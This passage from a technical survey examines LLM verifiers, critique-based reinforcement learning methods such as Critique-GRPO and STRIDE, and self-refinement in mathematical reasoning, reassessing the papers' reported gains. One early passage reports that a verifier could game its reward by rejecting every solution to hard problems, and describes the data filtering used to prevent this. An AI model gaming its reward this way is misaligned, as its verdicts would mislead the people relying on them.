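Both of these verifiers learned by imitating rationales that another model had written. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) instead treats verification as a true-or-false problem and trains a reasoning model on it by reinforcement learning. The model writes a check of any length and ends with 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one. It earns a reward of +1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. This training requires no supplied rationales, and the model can develop its own ways of checking. In the paper's examples, it sometimes follows the solution forward step by step and sometimes substitutes a result back into the conditions of the problem.

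The training data consisted of competition problems, each with 16 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Shi and Jin removed every problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong. With those problems included, the verifier could earn rewards by recognising hard problems and rejecting every solution to them. Training on the full set produced a less accurate verifier.

Training raised Heimdall's accuracy in judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. Taking a majority vote over many checks of each solution raised it to about 97.5%. Shi and Jin had used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the model to keep, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. Majority voting reached about 96% on it. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted without further training, was right 80.9% of the time on AIME 2024 and 75.3% on AIME 2025. Heimdall's accuracy was about 90% on solutions from two stronger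 models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They also devised a rule for choosing an answer that combines the verdicts with a vote. Suppose the generator writes N solutions, the verifier checks each one M times, and N_a of the solutions give answer a. If r(a) is the share of checks that accept those solutions, then

score(a) = r(a) − α × ln(N × M) / (N_a × M + 1)

The second term penalises answers with few checks, and α, set to 0.1, controls the size of the penalty. With 16 solutions and one check each, an answer that appears once and passes its check scores 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. An answer that appears ten times and passes nine checks scores 0.9 − 0.03 = 0.87, so it wins narrowly. As the number of checks grows, the penalty shrinks and the score depends mostly on the share of checks passed.

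On AIME 2025, the DeepSeek generator solved 54.2% of problems with one attempt, and a plain majority vote levelled off at 70%. Shi and Jin's rule reached 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 checks of each. It solved four more of the 30 problems than the vote did, using more than 16,000 checks per problem. A perfect verifier would have reached 93.3%.

Four of the problems had only one correct solution among the 256, and Heimdall identified it for one of them. Shi and Jin traced the three failures to weak spatial reasoning in the model they had started from.

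The researchers also tested the verifier on ten olympiad proofs, a type of problem absent from its training. It judged nine correctly, accepting both valid proofs and rejecting seven of the eight flawed ones. This is encouraging, but a verifier that rejected every proof would have judged eight correctly.

### Several turns and a calculator

A verifier that does all its arithmetic in words can repeat the solution's mistake. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a counting problem where the solution calculates the number of ways to choose 3 items from 34 as 5,884 instead of 5,984. A verifier that wrote a single rationale repeated the wrong figure and accepted the solution, while one that ran a line of Python found the error.

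The verifier works over several turns. It first plans which points to check, then checks them one at a time, with up to three calls to Python, and finally gives a verdict. It does this twice, once forward from the problem's conditions and once backward from the final answer. The score is the average probability of "True" over the two passes. Training began with 15,000 filtered examples of such checks and continued with GRPO on 50,000 more, with a reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict, as in Heimdall.

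The verifier, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (Qwen3-4B), chose among 128 solutions from an older Qwen model and reached 79.0% on MATH-500. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is measured against an outcome reward model that reached 53.8%. The best process reward model in the comparison reached 70.2%, and Qwen3-4B itself, reasoning in text before its verdict, reached 72.4%. The gain from the new design and training is therefore 6.6 points. On AIME 2024 the gain over Qwen3-4B was larger, from 36.7% to 53.3%, but this is a difference of only five problems. On GSM8K the process reward model scored higher than the verifier, with 95.4% against 93.3%.

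Python accounted for the smaller part of the verifier's improvement on MATH-500. In Zhang, Fu and colleagues' ablation, the verifier reached 77.4% without Python, five points above Qwen3-4B, and adding Python raised the score by another 1.6 points. On Gaokao2023, a set of problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the verifier gained 3.1 points without Python and another 2.3 with it. The full verifier also wrote about 8,300 tokens per solution, against about 2,600 for Qwen3-4B, so some of its advantage may come from checking for longer.

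### Reasons or extra computation?

Any verifier that writes its reasons before scoring may score more accurately mainly because of the extra computation, rather than the content of the reasons. Each token it writes takes another pass through the network.

A verifier can be trained to write reasons but give only a score when it is used. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took this approach with Math-Minos, the verifier in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to explain what was right or wrong in each step, using 30,000 examples from GPT-4. Then they trained it as an ordinary discriminative verifier. At test time it outputs only a number, in a single pass, so scoring takes no more computation than it would for a verifier trained without explanations.

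GPT-4 could not produce good explanations unaided. It judged 85% of GSM8K steps correctly but only 60% of MATH steps. Gao and colleagues therefore gave it the correct label for each step and asked only for the explanation, much as *Generative Verifiers* supplied a reference solution.

When choosing among 256 solutions from a Mistral model, the outcome version of Math-Minos reached 87.3% on GSM8K and 37.4% on MATH-500, compared with 86.2% and 35.9% without the explanations. The explanations improved the process version by 0.5 and 1.1 points. When used as a reward for reinforcement learning, the outcome version led to final generator accuracy 1.8 points higher on GSM8K and 1.5 points higher on MATH-500 than a plain outcome reward. Accuracy was higher with the explanations in all six comparisons, but 1.5 points on MATH-500 is only seven or eight problems.

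The benefit seems to come from the criticism itself, not merely from exposure to GPT-4's writing. When Gao and colleagues replaced the explanations with solutions by GPT-4, accuracy was 85.8% on GSM8K and 36.2% on MATH-500, about the same as with no first stage. The verifier did worse with explanations from a weak 7-billion-parameter model than with none. With good explanations, it needed far fewer labelled solutions, about 60,000 by their estimate, to overtake the plain verifier. Gao and colleagues later described this as a more than 700% improvement in data efficiency, based on the number of labelled solutions and excluding the work of producing the explanations.

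Reasons can therefore improve a verifier that does no extra computation when it scores, but the gains are modest. The larger gains in *GenPRM* came from verifiers that wrote at test time. Zhao and colleagues varied what the verifier wrote, and measured F1 on ProcessBench with eight checks averaged wherever it wrote anything:

| What the verifier writes for each step | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing before the verdict | 60.0 |
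| Code, without running it | 64.2 |
| Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| Analysis in words | 78.8 |
| Analysis, code and its output | 80.5 |

Analysis in words added 18.8 points, while code that was never run added only 4.2, although it also uses tokens. The kind of text evidently matters, though the two kinds may differ in length. Repeating the check matters less, since the full verifier scored 75.2 with only one check per step. That first check accounts for about 15 of the 20 points gained, and the other seven account for about 5.

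Other comparisons also suggest that computation isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had not been trained as a verifier, to write 32 rationales per solution. It did worse than much smaller Gemma models that had been trained as verifiers and wrote the same number. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote out its judgments at test time did worse than one that only gave a score. When they used the first model's verdicts to discard solutions before a majority vote, they got 84.7% on GSM8K, barely above the 84.1% from the vote alone. Heimdall's accuracy rose fastest early in training, before its checks began to get steadily longer, and levelled off later while the checks kept growing.

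Writing out reasons may let a verifier check a solution before scoring it, and training may determine how well it checks. The evidence is consistent with this view, but it does not show that each stated reason causes the verdict that follows. A stricter experiment would compare real checks with irrelevant text of the same length, or alter the error named in a rationale and measure whether the probability of "Yes" changes.

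Even when written checks are useful, the computation they require may be better used another way. Zhao and colleagues compared methods using the same number of tokens on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. Sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better when the token limit was small, and written checks gave the larger gain only when it was large.

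## What a number leaves out, and whether it matters

The generative verifier's rationale for rejecting Tim's $42 solution was that Hulu and Disney Plus cost $16 together. Ordinary GRPO would use only the score, 0.0015. Some researchers think this wastes the most useful part of the verifier's output. They argue that different errors can get the same score, so a generator that receives only the score can't distinguish them and has to keep sampling solutions until one happens to be right. In their view, a critique that locates and explains the error would shorten this search.

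*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the argument with the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One wrong step is 2x = 13 + 5, which adds 5 to the right side instead of subtracting it. Another is to jump straight to x = 3, when the answer is 4. Both steps score 0.2, but the written comments differ. The comment on 2x = 13 + 5 identifies the sign error. The comment on x = 3 points out that intermediate steps are missing but not that 3 is the wrong value, so even this invented critique is less helpful than it could be.

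*STRIDE* also makes the point in terms of information. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, each reward carries about 0.29 bits on average. If it never solves the problem, the rewards carry no information. A paragraph of text can hold far more, but the extra information may not be useful, since the paragraph could merely restate the problem. The bound leaves room for richer feedback, but experiments are needed to determine whether critiques provide it.

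### Problems that training had not solved

The central experiment comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics problems, with answer matching as the reward. Accuracy on a validation set levelled off at about 45% after 120 training steps. Training for longer or on eight times as many problems made little difference. When the trained model attempted each training problem four times, it failed every attempt on 29% of the problems.

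The researchers returned these failed solutions to the model with one of three messages and asked it to try again:

| Message to the generator | Correct revisions | Problems repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", with the correct answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique | 36.5% | 55.4% |

A problem counts as repaired if at least one of its revisions reached the right answer. The critic produced usable critiques for only 60% of the failed solutions, and the 36.5% applies to those. The critiques therefore repaired nearly eight times as many problems as the one-word verdict did, with fewer revisions per problem.

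The one-line messages may have given the generator little more than another try. A generator with a 2% chance of success per attempt would solve about 8% of problems in four attempts, even with no message. The experiment doesn't include four fresh attempts as a comparison, so it can't show whether the word "incorrect" helped.

GPT-4o wrote the critiques from a prompt that included the correct answer, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict agreed with the answer key. GPT-4o was not much better at math than the generator. *STRIDE* lists its scores as 76.6% on MATH-500 and 47.5% on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, while the generator scored 74.0% and 42.5% after GRPO. GPT-4o's main advantage was having the answer, which let it work backwards to find what had gone wrong.

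One published example shows how much information a critique can give the generator. The problem was to find the cosine of the angle at the tip of a cone whose base has the same area as the surface of its inscribed sphere. The failed solution used the formula r = Rh/(h + R), where r is the sphere's radius, R the radius of the base and h the cone's height. The critique objected to this formula, recommended the formula for the radius of a circle inscribed in a triangle, outlined the remaining steps and stated the final answer, 7/25. The generator in this example, Qwen3-8B, then solved the problem.

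However, the critique gave the wrong reason for its objection. It faulted the formula for leaving out the condition that the areas are equal, but the formula is wrong for any inscribed sphere, because the denominator should contain the cone's slant height instead of h. The critique still located the error and supplied a working method, so a critique can make the next attempt more likely to succeed even when part of it is false.

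The generator could simply have copied the answer, and because the experiment marked only final answers, a copied answer would count as a repair. The second row of the table is evidence against easy copying, since the generator almost never used the correct answer when it came in a single line. But that result is odd, because copying would have earned full marks. An answer at the end of a worked method may be easier to adopt than a bare one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report that when critiques contained expert solutions, models tended to write a few concluding sentences and the right answer instead of working through the steps. The jump from 7% to 55% therefore combines the effects of locating the error, suggesting a method and giving away the result.

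The benefit was smaller for a stronger generator. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, failed all four attempts on only 3.75% of the problems after GRPO. It corrected its answers on 20% of those after step-by-step critiques and on 9% after seeing only the word "incorrect", a difference of 17 problems out of 150. The problems it had failed were presumably harder, and the generator still has to carry out any method the critic outlines.

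### Turning a repair into training

Repairing a solution helps with one problem, but Critique-GRPO, the training method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built on this result, uses repairs to change the generator. The generator first writes seven solutions to a problem. A program marks each one 1 or 0 based on its final answer, and the critic writes a critique of each. If all seven are wrong, the generator revises them using the critiques. The method then adds one revision to the seven original solutions, choosing a correct revision if there is one. For a fair comparison, plain GRPO gets eight ordinary solutions.

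Suppose the seven solutions are wrong and the revision is right. The eight rewards average 0.125, so the revision's advantage is 0.875 and each wrong solution's is −0.125. Without the revision, every advantage would be zero.

The update treats the revision as a reply to the problem alone, with the failed solution and the critique removed from the prompt. This is how the generator can learn to solve the problem unaided. A revision may contain tokens that the generator would rarely write without the critique, and an ordinary update could barely change their probabilities. Critique-GRPO therefore reshapes the update for revisions, a step that its developers call policy shaping. Each token's contribution gets the weight

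weight = γp / (p + γ)²

where p is the probability of the token without the critique and γ is 0.1. The weight is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 0.09 for one with a probability of 0.9, so learning concentrates on the unfamiliar parts of the revision.

In Critique-GRPO, the text of the critique affects which solutions the generator finds, but not how they are scored. The usual reward of 1 or 0 still determines which solutions are reinforced. The method therefore supplements numerical feedback more than it replaces it, by helping the generator find solutions that can be rewarded.

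### What the critiques added to the results

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight tests, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO in the table is the variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It is the fairer baseline because Critique-GRPO doesn't divide by it either.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
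|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" and the answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

With full critiques, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.4 points over Dr. GRPO. When the critique was only the word "incorrect", which contains no more information than a reward of 0, the gain was 2.0 points. That part must come from the rest of the method, such as giving the generator another try and reshaping the update. The content of the critiques added another 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Qwen3-8B.

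The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time. Training on one randomly chosen revision raised the average from 42.7% to 43.3%, preferring correct revisions raised it to 44.0%, and reshaping the update raised it to 47.1%. Language feedback alone added 0.6 points, and the reshaping added 3.1. Their effects can't be fully separated, because the reshaping acts on revisions that the critiques made possible, but a good critique was evidently not enough without a suitable way of learning from the revision.

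Eleven competition problems account for more than four-fifths of the 4.4-point average gain, because each test counts equally in the average regardless of its size. Qwen2.5-7B solved nine more of the 40 problems on AMC 2023 and two more of the 30 on AIME 2024 than it did with Dr. GRPO. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, its score fell from 78.4% to 77.8%.

The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points over GRPO on AIME 2024 should be read with similar care. It amounts to five problems, and it comes from sampled attempts in a run where Qwen3-8B criticised its own solutions while seeing the correct answers. The gain was 10 points, or three problems, at temperature zero, and 6.7 points when averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

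The same run shows that training doesn't depend on a stronger critic. With its own critiques, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% over the eight tests, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. For Qwen2.5-7B, a specialised critic with 7 billion parameters gave slightly better results than GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters gave slightly worse ones. Knowing the answer seems to matter more than the critic's size. When Qwen3-8B had to judge and criticise its solutions without the answers, it averaged 66.1%, about the same as when the critique was just the word "incorrect". However, the two runs with self-critiques also differ in their rewards, because the model without the answers had to supply its own.

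Critique quality did affect training. When the researchers swapped the critics' "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, training became unstable and accuracy fell. Longer critiques were no better. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% with critiques of about 680 tokens and 46.0% with critiques of about 2,080.

The timing of the generator's learning from its corrected failures also mattered. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B only on correct revisions, without reinforcement learning, gave an average of 35.2%. Running GRPO to the end and then fine-tuning on repairs of the remaining failures gave 43.2%. Critique-GRPO reached 47.1% by mixing repairs into training throughout, so that the critiques addressed the errors the generator was making at the time.

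### Showing the generator several failures at once

Critique-GRPO revises each failed solution separately, although different failures may contain different parts of the right solution. Suppose one attempt at Tim's problem handles "each" incorrectly but includes Netflix, while another correctly calculates $16 for the pair but omits Netflix. Together, they contain everything needed to reach the right answer, $34.

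In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduce GOLF, a method that puts all of a group's failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt. The generator then uses this prompt to write a group of revisions. If none of the original attempts succeeded, GOLF replaces one of them with a randomly chosen correct revision before the update. GOLF also trains the generator to revise by applying GRPO to the revisions as a separate group. As the generator gets better at revising, it produces better revisions for training it to solve problems directly.

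In a preliminary test, combining critiques with other attempts produced better and more varied revisions than using either alone. Huang and colleagues report consistent gains in mathematics, but their main figure, a 2.2-fold improvement in sample efficiency, comes from chat and writing tasks judged by a language model. GOLF also beat Critique-GRPO on those tasks, by 9.3 points with a Llama generator and 2.3 with Qwen3-8B. These figures are weak evidence about mathematics, because several partial ideas may help more with open-ended writing than with a problem that has one right answer.

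### How much searching a critique could save

The claim that critiques shorten the search also has a mathematical form. Suppose a solution has L steps, each step has S options, and only one sequence of options is correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare the number of tries needed with three kinds of feedback:

- a score for the final answer only: up to S^L
- the location of the first error: up to S × L
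- the location of the first error and its correction: up to L

If a solution has 5 steps with 10 options each, a generator given only the final score may need 100,000 tries, since each failure rules out just one sequence. If a critic locates the first error, the generator can keep everything before it and change only that step, which takes at most 10 tries per step, or 50 in all. If the critic also supplies the correct step, 5 corrections are enough. Feedback that says only "incorrect" leaves the worst case at 100,000, which fits the few repairs it produced in the experiment.

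The calculation assumes the critic is right. If the error is in step 4 and the critic flags step 2, the generator throws away a correct step, and none of the nine alternatives will work. A critic that gets each correction right 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time. The formal analysis allows for random mistakes that average out over many critiques, but it doesn't cover a critic that misses the same error every time, as a model might if it misread the problem the same way the generator did.

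It also assumes that the generator searches blindly, which a trained language model does not. Suppose the generator picks the correct option 80% of the time at each step. It then solves the whole problem 33% of the time and needs about three tries on average without a critic. A critic that locates the first error reduces this only to about 2.3. If the generator picks correctly 30% of the time, it needs about 410 tries without a critic and about 13 with one. The critic therefore reduces the number of tries greatly on problems far beyond the generator's ability, but only slightly on those it often solves. Even these figures probably overstate the number of tries needed, since most problems can be solved in more than one way.

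### What repeated scores can teach

A single score doesn't say what went wrong, but GRPO compares many. Suppose the generator makes eight attempts at Tim's problem. Four misread "each" and fail. The other four read it correctly, and three of them reach $34 while one makes an arithmetic slip. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The advantages can then be added up for each part of the reasoning:

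| What the solution contains | Attempts | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The correct reading of "each" | 4 | +1.5 |
| The misreading | 4 | −1.5 |
| "Netflix costs $10" | 8 | 0 |

The update favours the correct reading over the misreading and has little effect on the harmless sentence about Netflix, although no one told the generator where the error was. This weakens the inference that the generator must search blindly because one score can't distinguish errors. Averaging over samples can locate an error, but only if some attempts avoid it and succeed, and doing so reliably takes many samples.

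Training on correctness alone has improved models substantially. In the Critique-GRPO experiments, plain GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 10.5 points, and full critiques added another 4.5. For Qwen3-32B, the largest generator in the paper, GRPO raised the average from 68.7% to 73.7%, and critiques from GPT-4o raised it to 77.6%. The plateau that motivated Critique-GRPO does occur with these models and training sets, but it doesn't establish a general limit on learning from numerical rewards.

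A generator can even learn from its failures without a critic. In *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the generator sees its earlier attempt, solves the problem again, and is rewarded only for correctness. The idea is that some errors are easier to repair than others. Suppose two wrong solutions both score 0, but one has a slip in the last line and the other uses a hopeless method. If the generator revises each eight times, it might succeed six times with the first and once with the second. The success rates distinguish the two errors even though every reward is still 0 or 1.

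Their method, CIPO, trains on these revisions alongside ordinary solutions. Some of the attempts it shows the generator are already correct, and it penalizes the generator for changing a correct attempt into a wrong one. If the generator starts to do this, CIPO shows it a higher proportion of correct attempts.

For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 46.8% before training, 59.8% after GRPO with 8 samples per problem and 61.1% after GRPO with 16. CIPO, which uses 8 ordinary samples and 8 revisions, reached 64.4%. Its gain over GRPO with 16 samples, the fair comparison, is 3.3 points, similar to Critique-GRPO's gain over Dr. GRPO. The models and tests differ, but the result makes it harder to credit all of Critique-GRPO's improvement to the critic's words.

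However, CIPO still needs an occasional success. Critiques have the most to offer on problems that the generator always fails, but these may provide no signal even on the second try, so Ren and colleagues deliberately favour problems of medium difficulty.

### Step scores against words

A process reward can show where an error is without explaining it. Tayal and colleagues, whose survey otherwise favours verbal feedback, attribute the success of step scores to this localisation. In the example from *STRIDE*, a score of 0.2 on 2x = 13 + 5 marks that step, rather than the original equation, as the one the generator should change, but it doesn't show that the 5 has the wrong sign.

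Ren and colleagues tested PRIME, a method that adds step scores to the outcome reward. It reached 62.9%, better than GRPO with 16 samples but below CIPO. Its training became unstable, so they reported its best result instead of its last. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that Critique-GRPO clearly beat PRIME on a mathematical Qwen model, and took this as evidence that written feedback works better than numerical scores. But they copied PRIME's scores from an earlier paper that used a different training set. Oat-Zero, which learned only from whether answers were correct, also beat PRIME on three of the five mathematics tests in the same table, so differences between the training recipes may explain much of the gap.

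*STRIDE*, a closer comparison, trains a generator and a verifier together, using only final answers as supervision. Without seeing the correct answer, the verifier comments on each step and labels it correct or incorrect. It earns a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key. When all of the generator's attempts at a problem fail and the verifier rightly rejects one, the generator restarts from the first step marked incorrect and from each earlier step, with the verifier's comments in its prompt. GRPO then rewards the restarts that reach the right answer.

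TANGO, STRIDE's main competitor, also trains a generator and a verifier together but converts the verifier's judgments into step scores. With a Qwen generator, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 37.0% after plain GRPO, 46.1% with TANGO and 51.1% with STRIDE. TANGO, using scores alone, thus achieved about two-thirds of STRIDE's improvement over GRPO. With a Llama generator, it achieved only about a third of a smaller improvement, as accuracy was 32.3% with GRPO, 33.5% with TANGO and 36.0% with STRIDE. Extra computation doesn't explain the Qwen results, since giving GRPO as much computing time as STRIDE raised its MATH-500 score by at most 0.6 points.

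STRIDE differs from TANGO in restarting failed solutions as well as in using words. Zhang, Ma and colleagues therefore tested the restarts with and without the comments. On MATH-500, where plain GRPO reached 74.6%, the results were:

| Where the generator restarts | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| At the step marked wrong | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| At that step and every earlier one | 79.1% | 84.6% |

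The comments added 3.7 points in one case and 5.5 in the other, which is the best evidence in these experiments that words help more than location alone. Restarting from several places without comments added 4.3 points, though it also gave the generator more attempts to learn from.

The top left figure fits poorly with the complexity argument. Locating the first error was supposed to reduce 100,000 tries to 50, yet restarting at the marked step gained only 0.2 points, probably because the verifier often marked the wrong step. Judged by OpenAI's GPT-5, the verifier's accuracy in locating errors was 8% at the start of training and 68% by the end. If the real error comes before the marked step, restarting there preserves it. Restarting from every earlier step guards against this.

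Poor verifiers do limited damage in STRIDE because a misleading comment usually leads to a group of restarts that all fail and so all get an advantage of zero. Step scores that enter the reward directly have no such safeguard, and adding them to STRIDE lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.6% to 82.6%. This favours keeping an unreliable verifier's judgments out of the reward, whether or not the generator reads its comments.

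On problems where every attempt had failed, the restarts from several places reached the right answer 3.8% of the time without comments and 6.8% with them. The comments nearly doubled the success rate, but it remained far below the 36.5% rate for revisions made with GPT-4o's critiques. The generators and problems differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, GPT-4o had the correct answer, while STRIDE's verifier, like a critic reading a solution to a new problem, did not.

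## Revising a solution after a critique: when it helps and when it harms

Refinement is a loop in which the generator solves the problem, a critic examines the solution, the generator revises it using the critique, and a stopping rule determines whether to continue. The critic can be a separate model or the generator itself with a different prompt. In the Critique-GRPO experiment, the generator revised only failed solutions. A new problem has no answer key to show which solutions have failed, so the critic will sometimes object to a correct one, and the generator may then replace it with a wrong one.

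### Repairs and spoiled solutions

The value of a round depends on two flows: wrong solutions that the revision repairs, and correct ones that it spoils. Five quantities determine them:

- a: the generator's initial accuracy
- f: the share of correct solutions that the critic wrongly flags
- b: the share of those flagged correct solutions that the revision spoils
- t: the share of wrong solutions that the critic flags
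- c: the share of those flagged wrong solutions that the revision repairs

Suppose the generator leaves unflagged solutions alone. A correct solution then turns wrong with probability fb, so a(1 − fb) of all solutions start correct and stay correct. A wrong solution turns correct with probability tc, which adds (1 − a)tc:

accuracy after one round = a(1 − fb) + (1 − a)tc

For example, a critic might flag 10% of correct solutions (f = 0.1) and 60% of wrong ones (t = 0.6), and revision might spoil half of the flagged correct solutions (b = 0.5) and repair 40% of the flagged wrong ones (c = 0.4). If the generator gets 700 of 1,000 problems right, the critic flags 70 correct solutions, of which revision spoils 35, and 180 wrong ones, of which revision repairs 72. Accuracy rises from 70% to 73.7%. If the generator gets 950 right and the rates stay the same, revision spoils about 48 correct solutions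 and repairs only 12 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 91.5%.

The two flows balance when a × fb = (1 − a) × tc, which gives

break-even accuracy = tc / (tc + fb) = 0.24 / 0.29, or about 83%

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls fb the harm rate and tc the recovery rate, and points out that a small harm rate can cancel a much larger recovery rate when the generator is strong. At 95% accuracy there are 19 correct solutions for every wrong one, so a harm rate of about 1.3% cancels a recovery rate of 24%. A strong generator therefore needs a critic that rarely flags correct solutions, even if it misses more errors. A critic that flagged half as many wrong solutions (t = 0.3) but only 1% of correct ones would raise the break-even point from 83% to 96%.

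Strong generators may also make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors were more often in setup or logic. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% after three rounds, while DeepSeek's stayed at 20% after the first. The paper attributes this difference to calculation mistakes being easier to catch on review than a flawed approach.

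If the rates never changed, repeated rounds would move any generator's accuracy towards the break-even point. The generator that started at 70% would rise to 73.7%, then 76.3%, then 78.2%, and the one that started at 95% would keep falling. In practice the rates change, partly because revision fixes the easiest errors first.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Using an answer key to stop the loop whenever the answer is correct prevents revision from turning correct answers into wrong ones. In that case f is 0 and t is 1, so accuracy becomes a + (1 − a)c and can't fall. This matters when reading the early literature, because some methods used the correct answer to decide when to stop.

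Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, did little for mathematics without outside help. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints the original results: GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) is the best-known statement of this problem. According to the summary in Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models that don't know whether their answer was right often make it worse when asked to correct it, and earlier gains frequently came from using the answer key to decide when to stop.

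In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) tried to make self-correction work through training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on step-by-step critiques of solutions and on revisions that restart from the first step marked wrong. They kept a critique of a wrong solution only if a revision based on it reached the right answer. At test time, the model criticised and revised its own solutions without an answer key.

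Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K but only from 57.6% to 57.8% on MATH-500, a gain of one problem. Zheng and colleagues also report what happened to the flagged solutions in each round. Converted from percentages into approximate numbers of problems, and always compared with the first solution, the flows were:

| Test and round | Correct solutions spoiled | Wrong solutions repaired | Accuracy |
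|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, round 1 | 29 | 29 | 91.7% |
| GSM8K, round 7 | 11 | 32 | 93.3% |
| MATH-500, round 1 | 49 | 28 | 53.4% |
| MATH-500, round 7 | 28 | 29 | 57.8% |

The first round of revision on MATH-500 spoiled more solutions than it repaired. The critic flagged about 24% of the correct solutions, and revision spoiled 71% of those. It also flagged about 75% of the wrong solutions, but revision repaired only 18% of those. Later rounds mostly restored correct solutions that the first round had spoiled, and the number of repairs hardly changed. On GSM8K, the critic flagged only about 5% of the correct solutions, so revision helped even though the generator started above 90% accuracy. The 83% in the worked example is therefore not a general limit.

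One of their ablations shows that a harsh critic can make refinement harmful. When they trained the model only on critiques by GPT-4-Turbo, it flagged 94% of its wrong solutions to MATH-500 instead of 74%, but refinement lowered its accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%. Nearly all the solutions in that training set were wrong, which probably biased the critic toward finding errors.

The full Critic-CoT model was more useful for filtering solutions than for refining them. Discarding the ones it flagged before a majority vote over 512 solutions raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.4% to 68.4%. A mistaken objection removes only one of the 512 solutions from the vote, but in refinement it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

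### Critics that do better, with and without a fair comparison

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) counted how many wrong answers a separate critic corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct first solved 7 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then criticised each solution and gave a revised answer. Without training as a critic, it corrected one wrong answer and made two right answers wrong. After reinforcement learning on the quality of its reflections, it corrected nine and made one wrong, which raised accuracy from 23.3% to 50.0%.

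This is weaker evidence for refinement than it seems, because both critics scored higher on AIME 2024 when they solved the problems alone than when they started from the weaker model's solution. Alone, the untrained reasoning model averaged 55.6% and the trained one 63.1%. The system would therefore have done better to ignore the weaker model's solution and have the critic solve the problem. The faulty solution may have misled the critic, although with 30 problems the differences are imprecise.

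In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the critic and the generator were both built on Qwen3-8B, so the critic had no obvious advantage in size. The critic saw no answer key. The generator could use tools such as Python, and it revised every solution once. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 46.7% on AIME 2025 and from 90.4% to 93.8% on MATH-500. The AIME gains are only three and two problems, but the MATH-500 gain is 17, so revision must have fixed at least 17 of the 48 problems the generator first got wrong. This is the best evidence here that a critic can help a generator that is already right nine times out of ten. However, Fan and colleagues don't report how much a second independent attempt, or a vote among several, would have raised accuracy.

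### Refining against resampling

Instead of revising a flagged solution, the generator can start again. Revision is better only if it is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt at the same problem. If the generator solves a problem 40% of the time, a 40% repair rate is no improvement over starting again, and the critique has used tokens that could have gone toward another attempt.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) studies this question theoretically. As in the search calculation for Critique-GRPO, the advantage over resampling comes from locating the first wrong step. The model doesn't need to find that step reliably in a single look, as long as it eventually finds it after seeing the same failure repeatedly.

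Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found in *Refining Over Resampling* that revision helps. Their system samples eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, self-critique and correction, and takes a majority vote over the results. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached 58.0% on MATH-500, compared with 29.4% for a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions.

Little of this gain came from the critiques. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique step and kept the rest of the loop, the results were:

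| Test | 1.5B, no critique | 1.5B, critique | Math-7B, no critique | Math-7B, critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
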